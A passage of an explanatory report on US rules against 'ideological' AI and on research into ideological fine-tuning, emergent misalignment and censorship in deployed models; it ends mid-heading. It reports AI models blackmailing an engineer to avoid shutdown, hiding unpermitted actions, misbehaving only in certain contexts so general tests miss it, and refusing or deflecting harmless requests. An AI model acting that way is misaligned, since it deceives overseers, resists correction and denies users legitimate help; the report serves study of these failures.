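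Critics of the American order argue that it imposes an ideology while claiming to ban them all. The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argues that the policy would in practice require technology companies to conform to the administration's views. In an article carried by Jewish World Review, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit group, pointed out that the order rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. The order lists critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that make up DEI in AI, but has no matching list of conservative ideas.

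A defender of the order could answer that DEI is only an example. The binding text covers all "ideological dogmas", so it would also exclude a model that manipulated its answers in favour of Christian nationalism or free-market economics. The budget office left DEI out of the principle, which supports this reading.

But the order's wording matters less than how officials apply it, and they know which ideas the president had in mind. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. In the terms philosophers use for states, the order's text may be neutral in its justification while the policy is not neutral in its aim.

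The order's two principles can also conflict. Whether employers unconsciously discriminate against black applicants is partly a factual question, and researchers study it by sending out matched applications under different names. A model that accurately summarised those studies would satisfy the truth-seeking principle, but it would also use a concept that the order lists as part of DEI. Brookings asks what freedom from such dogmas means in practice, which the order doesn't specify.

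This objection is strong against the 2025 order and the first GSA draft but weaker against the October 2026 clause, which mostly requires accuracy. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Will that the final wording leaves less opportunity for "political weaponization", though officials could still use it to pressure a company. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but worries that "ideological" could come to mean whatever the government has decided to avoid.

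The same worry applies to any future administration. A Democratic president could leave the clause unchanged and use it to suspend models for unsolicited scepticism about climate policy. People who trust the current government to apply a vague standard may not trust the next one to do so.

### Buying a model and punishing its maker

The American dispute is also about free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution generally prevents the government from forcing people to express a view or penalising them for one. Jain thinks the order could face a challenge on these grounds, depending on how agencies apply it.

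The usual reply is that the government is only choosing what to buy. A labour department that needs a tool to summarise public comments on the minimum wage has an obvious reason to reject one that favours employers, just as it could reject one that makes arithmetic errors. MLex, a regulatory news service, says the government can't ban types of speech but may send a message through its spending. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), thinks the order is probably constitutional and its principles reasonable, if imperfectly stated.

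This reply works well as long as the condition applies only to what the government is buying. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive federal money for fighting AIDS, because the rule reached beyond the programme the government was funding. Language models raise a similar problem because large ones are expensive to train, so a company may well sell the government the same model it offers everyone else. If the company retrains that model to satisfy a federal buyer, the public gets the government's version of neutrality too.

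Companies can avoid changing their public models to meet the government's conditions by giving it a separate version. Anthropic already supplies Claude Gov models to national security agencies, and any company can write a separate system prompt at little cost. The government's argument as a buyer is stronger the less a condition forces a company to change its public model.

A second limit concerns the company's own speech. The federal district court for Northern California ruled on a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The case did not involve the order on woke AI. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and had publicly defended its position. In February, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using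 its products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

The court ruled in August that these measures were unlawful retaliation for protected speech. It agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but distinguished contractual power from sovereign power. When the government ends or refuses a contract, it uses contractual power, and courts weigh its interests as a customer against the company's right to speak. Courts give it much less leeway when it uses sovereign power, as it does when it makes an example of a company by barring other businesses from dealing with it. The court added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test for contractual power.

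On this reasoning, an agency could probably decline a model because its answers about wages were lopsided, but the government couldn't blacklist the developer for holding left-wing views. At the hearing, the government's lawyer declined to say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, but the court said it would be. The hard cases lie between judging the product and punishing the developer's views. Suppose an agency suspended a model for "unsolicited ideological content" a week after the developer's chief executive criticised the president. It would look like an ordinary contract decision, and the company would have to show that the criticism was a substantial reason for it.

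The ruling may not be final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported at the time that the government was expected to appeal. Anthropic was also fighting a separate designation in Washington, D.C., where judges had declined to block it in April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

### After the November 2026 midterms

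Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Their win doesn't repeal the rules on federal purchases, which come from the president and his agencies. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives the Democrats 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. Both are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a law repealing the order would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. GSA plans to put its clause through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, so the wording could change again.

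The election gives Democrats the power to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. WilmerHale expects them to examine how companies test their models, and thinks they may ask about bias testing, especially where a model's bias matches a foreign government's narratives. Companies could then have to answer to two sets of politicians with different ideas of bias. For example, a congressional committee might criticise a company for removing an answer about systemic racism that an agency had marked as ideological.

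Trump has since made it riskier for contractors to talk to Congress. *Democrats demand Trump not cut contractors who talk with Congress* (Bangura, 2026) reports that an order of 20 November threatens to cancel the contracts of businesses that cooperate with Congress. *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that the order makes the White House a gatekeeper between businesses and Congress and lets agencies suspend or debar companies that don't comply. Democrats had asked Trump to revoke the order by 4 December.

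This order affects who can check the government's definition of neutrality, though it isn't specific to AI. If an agency suspends a model for ideological content, the company that made it probably knows more than almost anyone outside the agency about what the model wrote and what officials objected to. The order gives a company that depends on federal contracts a strong reason not to tell Congress.

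## What does fine-tuning on one ideology do to a model's character?

Fine-tuning a model on one ideology usually shifts its answers on political subjects that don't appear in the training examples, and a few hundred examples can be enough. There is much less evidence that it changes how a model behaves outside politics.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general-purpose model on 1,000 socialist answers about wages. There are three possible outcomes:

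- The model changes only on wages.
- It also moves left on other political subjects, such as policing and immigration.
- Its conduct changes on requests that have nothing to do with politics. For example, it starts giving careless medical advice.

A developer who wants a socialist assistant would probably welcome the spread of socialist views to other political subjects, but a change in the model's general behavior would be a problem for anyone who used it, whatever their politics.

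### Rozado's partisan models

In 2023 Rozado built RightWingGPT to have the opposite political slant from ChatGPT. He started from Davinci, a version of GPT-3. According to *The Crazy Years*, a forum thread that quotes his description, the original training set contained 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political tests and 489 longer answers on political subjects. Rozado expanded the set to 5,282 examples by using another model to rephrase these answers, and he spent less than $300 on computing.

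He later made LeftWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT in a similar way. The Fulcrum describes a chatbot that combines the three and gives a left-wing, a right-wing and an "integrating" answer to every prompt.

RightWingGPT's scores on political tests can't show much about whether fine-tuning changed the model beyond what it was trained on, because its training set included answers to such tests. Rozado's comparison of models' wording with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress is more informative. Each of the two partisan models leaned toward the expected party, but the comparison covered only political text, so it doesn't show whether the models' other behaviour changed.

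### From one political topic to another

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, tested whether a political slant learned on one subject spreads to others. They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six subjects: crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 also wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, without naming the political side. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 answers from one side on one subject, after removing any questions that touched on the other five.

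Each model's score was the share of its answers that leaned right minus the share that leaned left. A hypothetical model that gives 70% left-leaning, 20% neutral and 10% right-leaning answers would score 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. If fine-tuning changed its answers to 10% left-leaning and 80% right-leaning, it would score +0.7, a shift of 1.3 out of a possible 2.

Both models moved in the intended direction on most subjects, including ones absent from the training data. For example, GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science after training on right-leaning answers about race. Some of its shifts on the economy came close to the maximum of 2.

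Smaller amounts of data also had an effect. A hundred left-leaning answers about gender moved Llama 2 from roughly neutral on immigration to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning answers barely moved it on immigration but moved it clearly to the right on race and the economy. The slant remained when Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 partisan answers with about 50,000 general ones.

GPT-4 both wrote the partisan answers and judged the results, so it might have been recognising its own phrasing. The researchers found the same pattern with the Political Compass Test and with a different model as judge. A more serious weakness is that their test prompt asked for an answer reflecting "a distinct political ideology", which pushed the models towards a position even though the prompt allowed neutral answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence of which side a fine-tuned model takes when asked to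 take one, but weaker evidence of how it answers ordinary questions.

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) compared ways of making a partisan model. They used a larger model to filter right-leaning posts from Truth Social and left-leaning posts from Reddit, which gave them 9,000 right-leaning examples and 11,000 left-leaning ones. They also made smaller sets of 2,800 and 2,300 examples in which each question had two answers, one from each side. Training on these pairs makes the preferred side's answer more likely relative to the other side's.

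The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Mistral using LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. This needed only one graphics processor. Both models moved towards the chosen side on the Political Compass Test and in GPT-4's ratings of their answers. Training on questions with answers worked much better than training on unstructured text.

Agiza and colleagues didn't keep any political subjects out of the training data, so their results can't show whether a model learns opinions only on the subjects it was trained on or extends them to others. The results do show that the choice of data affects more than a model's position. One of their right-leaning models called public education "a joke" and a way to indoctrinate children. A conservative could argue for school choice without writing like that, but a model that learns from social media can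 pick up the tone along with the opinion.

### Matched tests on the left and right

The most direct test of both left-leaning and right-leaning fine-tuning is *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, July 2026). The researchers wrote 200 questions about economics and gave each a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. The answers were dry and academic, and stayed on economics. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then asked the copies about other subjects, such as criminal justice, the environment and culture.

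Across the other political subjects, the right-leaning copy shifted by an average of −0.19 and the left-leaning copy by +0.17, where positive numbers mean a shift to the left. Both also shifted on everyday subjects such as food and holidays, but hardly at all on deliberately empty questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Their scores on a school mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

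Ordinary business data had a similar effect. Training on 62 practical questions about finance and pricing, answered from a left-wing or right-wing perspective, produced about three-quarters of the shift. Training on 50 workplace questions, answered in the style of a human resources consultant interested in diversity, moved the model left by 0.15. A company could therefore give a model a political slant while trying only to teach it about pensions or hiring.

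Graham and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a prompt that contained five of the training examples. On economics, the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects it produced much less, especially with the right-leaning examples. If a party only wants a model that argues for its economic policy, a prompt would probably have fewer side effects than fine-tuning.

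The researchers then wrote 85 questions that probed for hard-right views and 85 that probed for hard-left ones. A judge scored how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1:

| Training data | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| False claims about food safety | 0.63 | 0.60 |

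The left-leaning copy changed mostly on hard-left questions, as expected if it had learned a left-wing outlook. The right-leaning copy became more extreme on both sets of questions by about the same amount, which is harder to explain as learning a right-wing outlook. Fine-tuning on false claims about food safety had by far the largest effect, though the claims had no obvious political slant. Some of the extremity therefore probably comes from fine-tuning making a model less restrained or more likely to agree with whatever a question suggests.

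Many of these questions invited extreme answers. In one example, the left-leaning copy defended revolutionary violence when asked to make the strongest case for it, which a neutral model might also do. Eight open questions about what the model thought of particular groups are better evidence, because they didn't suggest an answer. The right-leaning copy gave extreme answers to these 28% of the time, and the original never did.

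Other results from the study suggest that the size of the effect depends on the style of the answers, the model, and the mix of training data. Rewriting the answers in a friendly chatbot style weakened the effect. In a smaller model, Gemma 3, the shifts were −0.04 and +0.09. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of general data, the left-leaning copy kept about half its shift and still leaned left on all ten political subjects, while the right-leaning copy kept a clear shift on only two. The copy trained on balanced answers also ended up to the right of the original, so part of the right-leaning copy's shift may come from academic economics in general.

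Other experiments have found no partisan pattern. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites, and another to name teams from the South. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. But the two copies gave similar answers to nine political questions, and both differed noticeably from the original. For instance, both supported gun rights more than the original did, but they also supported abortion.

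The copies' explanations were often incoherent, so Terry suggests that the training may have added noise or simply taught the model to express opinions. The result is consistent with the economics experiment, because a list of about 100 team names contains very little ideology compared with 200 paragraphs about taxes and regulation. When Graham and colleagues trained on musical taste, they did find a clear partisan shift, but they had written the answers to sound like a conservative country fan or a progressive pop fan.

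*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports fine-tuning several models on eight data sets, some with political text and some without. The type of data made no significant difference to the models' scores. However, the study compared political with non-political text, and political text need not favour one side. The result still suggests that a changed score after political fine-tuning may come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the political content, so a study needs opposed versions of the same data and a balanced control.

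Judging by these experiments, a model trained on answers that consistently express one side's reasoning will probably shift toward that side on other political subjects too. How far it will shift is much less clear, since the same method moved one model several times as far as another.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour more widely comes from training on computer code. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answers that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples.

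*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model in that experiment gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

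As a control, Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on nearly identical flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the misalignment seems to depend on what the examples imply about whoever wrote them. Insecure code harms someone who asked for a working program but helps a teacher who asked for an example of a flaw.

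Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports it in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of models. Unlike a jailbroken model, which has been tricked into complying with requests it should refuse, a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse a directly harmful request but give disturbing answers to open questions about power or society.

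General tests can miss misalignment caused by fine-tuning. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work on models that misbehave only in certain contexts. Adding harmless data to the training set, or fine-tuning on such data afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests, but the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the training data. If partisan fine-tuning works the same way, a developer who tests a socialist model only on recipes and travel plans could miss bad behaviour that appears when a user mentions wages.

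### The persona explanation

One explanation for both kinds of spread is that fine-tuning strengthens a whole persona. Pretraining text comes from many sorts of people, so a model learns which opinions, styles and habits tend to go together. Fine-tuning on answers from one sort of person can make that person's other traits more likely too. A model that learns to oppose a minimum wage might also start opposing gun control, because the same writers often oppose both.

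Even entirely harmless training data can change a model's general behavior. In another experiment cited by Terry, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it then behaved in general as if it were from the 19th century. Adopting the period was apparently the simplest way to fit the examples, even though learning a list of old names would have been enough.

Graham and colleagues saw similar patterns in their models' answers. Their right-leaning economics model would discuss claims about race and intelligence when they were presented academically, but resisted conspiracy theories. A model trained on a classical music snob's opinions moved right on some subjects and left on the environment. This mixture fits a professor better than a typical conservative. However, these observations come from selected answers, and the researchers did not look inside the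 models for a persona.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues examined four open models with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into recognisable features. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened ones related to safety and to being an assistant. When the researchers strengthened a single feature in a normal model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. Adjusting features in a misaligned model brought it almost back to normal.

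Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before fine-tuning begins. He used a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. It reads that answer twice, once with a description of the speaker as reckless and once with a description of the speaker as cautious.
3. Because the words are identical, the difference in internal activity reflects only who the model has been told is speaking.
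4. Repeating this in four subject areas gives four sets of differences, which overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

He then fine-tuned the model on misaligned data while blocking this shared pattern. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned on misaligned data produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

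This is strong evidence that the misalignment in that model depends on a general "reckless speaker" pattern. But blocking the pattern stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data as well as from spreading it. Betley's control result also did not replicate in his own models. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The role of implied intent may therefore depend on the model.

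Other findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model adopts a single, consistent villain persona. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some versions behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a comparison in which telling a model to play an evil character produced a different pattern of harmful answers from fine-tuning on harmful data.

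Despite these doubts, the explanation seems promising for politics, because ordinary text very often links opinions on guns with opinions on taxes. Graham and colleagues also cite work from 2026 that identified "general political neurons", parts of a model that connect its positions on different political topics. Neither point shows that a right-wing or left-wing persona overlaps with the deceptive and manipulative features that appear in emergent misalignment. If they don't overlap, partisan fine-tuning could shift a model's positions on many political topics without changing the rest of its conduct.

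### Training that stays narrow

When developers fine-tune models to behave better, the improvement often spreads much less than they would like. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied earlier Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which a model faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. Misbehaviour on their tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

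Examples in which the model also explained its values worked far better and reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. But training on examples so similar to the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits of its behaviour. In the most efficient data, which looked quite different from the test, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave careful advice. Training on this data matched the best results from the test-like examples with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on the audits.

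Training on documents also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well, few of which resembled the tests. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later training.

These results come from Anthropic's own models and tests, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. The results also concern ethics, so applying them to ideology takes some guesswork. A few thousand answers that favour higher wages without explaining why might teach a model little beyond wages. Essays that explain why workers deserve a larger share of what they produce would probably affect its views on more topics, because the reasons also apply to rents, healthcare and taxes.

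Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that political views spread widely after fine-tuning on answers of under 100 words. The most likely reason for the difference is that pretraining had already linked political opinions to one another, but had not linked polite refusals in a chat window to good behaviour in a story about blackmail. A little fine-tuning seems to change many opinions at once when such links exist, but a developer has to build them when they don't.

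A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from the same answers. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing a specification of their intended values, then fine-tuned the models. Two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the specification in the documents. The same could happen with political data. A socialist, a Christian democrat and a nationalist might all support a higher minimum wage, so training a model on a thousand answers supporting an increase doesn't determine whose views on immigration it will share.

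A model's character may not hold in every setting, even if its developer has spent years on it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports notable unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including attempts to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a fictional scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. A socialist model might likewise drop its socialism when a user gives it another name or asks it to write code.

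This limits how much a label such as "socialist model" can predict. The developer's tests may show a consistent character in political conversation, but the model could behave quite differently in settings that the training data didn't cover.

### Ideology and the treatment of dissent

Emergent misalignment from insecure code does not prove that ideological training makes a model authoritarian. The code examples harm the person who asked for help. Betley's control, in which the user asks for insecure code for a security course, suggests that this implied intent caused most of the effect. An openly socialist answer about wages doesn't deceive or sabotage anyone, so in that respect it is more like the code in the control.

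Some ideological data would be closer to the insecure code. If the training answers mock opponents or invent statistics, a model can learn to do the same by imitation, without generalizing from other behavior. One of Agiza and colleagues' right-leaning training examples includes a question about how the model checks its sources. The preferred answer relies on institutions that share the model's values, and the rejected one compares several reputable outlets. This example teaches the model a way of handling evidence as well as an opinion.

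In the right-leaning set of paired answers, the rejected answer usually gives the Democratic view, so training makes the model less likely to state it. The model could also become worse at explaining that view when a user asks, but the paper doesn't test for this. A developer could reduce the risk by including examples in which the model keeps its own position and still describes the opposing case fairly.

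*Knowingly Wrong* argues that training models to contradict what they otherwise treat as true can induce misalignment. It builds on the finding that fine-tuning on invalid solutions to maths problems strengthened an internal pattern associated with evil behaviour. If this applies to politics, training a model on a doctrine that conflicts with well-known facts may also cause misalignment. Training it to insist that no minimum wage has ever eliminated a job would then be much more dangerous than training it to say that higher wages are worth some job losses.

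Chen and colleagues' results on the Political Compass Test are the closest thing to direct evidence about authoritarianism. Training on right-leaning answers moved models towards the "authoritarian right" quarter of the chart, and training on left-leaning answers moved them towards the "libertarian left". But the test scores opinions on issues such as the death penalty, which someone can support while defending a free press. An "authoritarian" score doesn't show whether a model would describe its opponents' views honestly.

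Questionnaires may also exaggerate how much fine-tuning changes a model's behavior. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian answers, found that all the models it tested agreed substantially with authoritarian statements in psychological questionnaires but expressed such views much less in realistic tasks. A model whose Political Compass Test score shifts after fine-tuning might therefore discuss wages much as it did before.

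Evidence on how partisan models write about opponents is limited. An audit of nine politically aligned language models compared fine-tuning with prompts that told a model to play a partisan. The fine-tuned models used less angry and toxic language about people with other ideologies than the role-playing ones. However, the fine-tuned models also made up more facts and did worse on reasoning tasks. Made-up facts could matter more to a user than rudeness, but the increase in errors may be a side effect of fine-tuning in general.

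In a proper test, researchers would fine-tune separate copies of one model on left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers to the same questions, as Graham and colleagues did. They would then ask each copy for the best case against its own position and have people who hold the opposing view judge whether the answer was fair. They would also ask each copy whether the government should jail its critics or close hostile newspapers, and check its honesty on tasks unrelated to politics.

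If the partisan copies on both sides failed and the other copies didn't, that would be good evidence that training on one ideology itself damages a model's conduct. If only one side's copy failed, the more likely cause would be the content of that ideology or the way its supporters wrote the answers. The published results on GPT-4.1 cover the spread of opinions and some extreme answers, but not the request to make the other side's best case.

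## How do deployed models with a built-in ideology behave?

Models released with a built-in political line mostly behave like ordinary assistants until a user raises a topic the line covers. Chinese models then often refuse to answer or change the subject. Arya, a chatbot from the far-right social network Gab, has presented falsehoods as its beliefs. Grok's answers have varied with its instructions, its version and the user's politics.

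A slanted answer doesn't prove that anyone designed the slant, because it could also come from the training text. The design is documented if a developer has described it, a law requires it or outsiders have seen the instructions. Otherwise, the design is an inference from the model's behaviour.

| Model | Who built it | Where the line comes from | Did users know? | Opposing views | Ordinary tasks |
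|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Qwen and others | Chinese companies, under state rules | Training and filters | The rules are public, but refusals may give other reasons | Often refuses or deflects on China | Strong, with some needless refusals |
| Xi Jinping Thought chatbot | An academy under China's internet regulator | Training texts | Yes | Unknown | Built for office work |
| Arya | Gab | System prompt, apparently | They knew its politics but not its instructions | Little evidence | Little evidence |
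| Grok | Elon Musk's company xAI | System prompt, perhaps also training | Partly | Depends on the topic and the user | Mostly normal, but disrupted in May 2025 |
| R1 1776 | Perplexity, from a DeepSeek model | Fine-tuning | Yes | Answers more, but balance is untested | Little changed, according to Perplexity |

### Do models share their makers' politics?

The broadest comparison comes from Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They tested 19 models from eight countries in up to six languages, using a method that resembles ordinary use more than a questionnaire does:

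1. They asked a model to tell them about a political figure, such as Edward Snowden, without asking for an opinion.
2. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".
3. They repeated this for 3,991 people and averaged the ratings by political tags, such as support for the European Union.

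Both the maker's region and the language of the prompt affected the ratings. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably. Chinese models prompted in Chinese gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country also differed. Alibaba's Qwen favoured people associated with sustainability and with disadvantaged groups, while a model from Baidu, which sells mainly within China, favoured supporters of central planning. Among American models, Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures the most, and an early version of Grok preferred figures associated with national sovereignty.

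The title claims more than the study shows. The researchers didn't measure what any creator believes, and they say they didn't try to identify the causes of the differences. They also found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were ideologically similar to Grok, which is hard to explain by the politics of the three companies' leaders. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so a model that considers praise of Lenin neutral would have rated its own praise of him as neutral. The study is stronger evidence that models from different regions describe the same people differently than that each model expresses its maker's ideology.

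### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Chinese law requires models offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so it is documented that these models have a political line. How each company complies is mostly private, but the internet regulator has published a few details. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), quote the regulator's report that the developer BaiChuan dropped questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. Other companies improved the systems that block politically sensitive content. Companies therefore exercise at least some of the control through training data and filters.

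Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. These are the refusal rates for questions in Chinese:

| Model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% |
| Ernie Bot, from Baidu (2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% |
| Five American models (2023 and 2025) | 0–3% |

Some answers were worse than a refusal. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key parts of the correct one. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Another answered a question about internet censorship by saying that the government manages the internet lawfully. Ignorance probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's overall rate, since it was the most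 capable of the four Chinese models, though any single false answer could be an ordinary mistake.

Several results suggest that regulation is an important cause of the refusals. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, and a model's country of origin mattered more than the language of the question. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. But its academic origins might also explain why it refused less, and Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that the rules caused the refusals.

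Users may not realise they have run into a political restriction. ChatGLM would apologise and explain that, as an AI assistant, it could only provide objective information. Ernie Bot responded to some prompts by suggesting a new topic and then erasing the conversation.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models, including DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 and Doubao. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, then changed only the place names and the word for the government. In English, the models refused this often:

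| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| A foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| An invented place | 29% | 0% |

Kimi gave a practical plan to a user who wanted to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but it declined the same request for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. Because only the city changed, this is strong evidence that the Chinese models treat their own country's politics as a special case. The American models were also more cautious about China, so some of the effect may not come from Chinese regulation.

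The Chinese models refused most often when users asked for help organising other people. They refused 60% of these requests, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54% of organising requests even when the activity supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people onto the streets.

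The models were less tolerant than those censors, however, and refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. They could usually distinguish such criticism from mobilisation. When only asked to classify it, three of the four correctly labelled it as non-mobilising 95% of the time. Companies may make their models refuse more than necessary because a forbidden answer is worse for them than an unnecessary refusal, but Liu and colleagues couldn't test this explanation.

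The models refused less often in Chinese than in English but deflected more. About 23% of their political answers in Chinese avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. A test that counted only refusals would therefore make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were. The figures can't be compared with Pan and Xu's earlier results to tell whether censorship has increased, because Pan and Xu asked for information, while Liu and colleagues mostly asked for help.

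On topics other than Chinese politics, the same models are capable and fairly ordinary. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found early on that the best of them were close behind ChatGPT on questions that triggered no censorship. But the restrictions can also block harmless requests. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks have inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

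DeepSeek doesn't appear to have a fixed line on some Western disputes. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), scripted users revealed their politics in conversation and then asked six assistants whether abortion should be legal. DeepSeek declined to take a position in 76% of its answers. When it did take one, its answers averaged 0.1 for strongly conservative users and as high as 8.2 for liberal users, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

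Some Russian models, like Chinese ones, refuse more in their home language. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found very high refusal rates in Russian for GigaChat and YandexGPT, both Russian models. Some of these refusals may not be evasions, because the researchers also counted answers in which a model said it didn't know the person.

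Waight and colleagues found that American models can pick up Chinese state narratives from their training text. But Fortune (2026) notes that the evidence doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Two models could produce the same flattering sentence about the Chinese government, one because the law requires it and the other because of what happened to be in its training text.

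### The chatbot trained on Xi Jinping Thought

In May 2024, an academy under China's internet regulator announced a chatbot trained on Xi Jinping Thought, the official doctrine named after China's leader. Engadget's *Sure, why not* reports that the training texts included government regulations, state media reports and more than 12 books attributed to Xi. One document mentioned him over 86,000 times.

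The chatbot trained on Xi Jinping's political ideology may be a less pure example of a single-ideology model than it sounds. According to The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology*, six of its seven databases mostly concerned information technology. Table.Media's *Dessert* (2024) describes it as an aid for digital administration tasks, such as searching databases, with Xi's philosophy playing only a secondary role.

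In its report on the launch, AP added that the model was only for internal use, so the public couldn't ask it to explain a criticism of Xi. Its training material is fairly well documented, but there is less information about how it treats dissent. A model trained on official texts might state the party's doctrine accurately, refuse to discuss anything else, or invent a weak version of the opposing case, and the announcement doesn't show which of these this one does.

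### Gab's Arya and other openly ideological assistants

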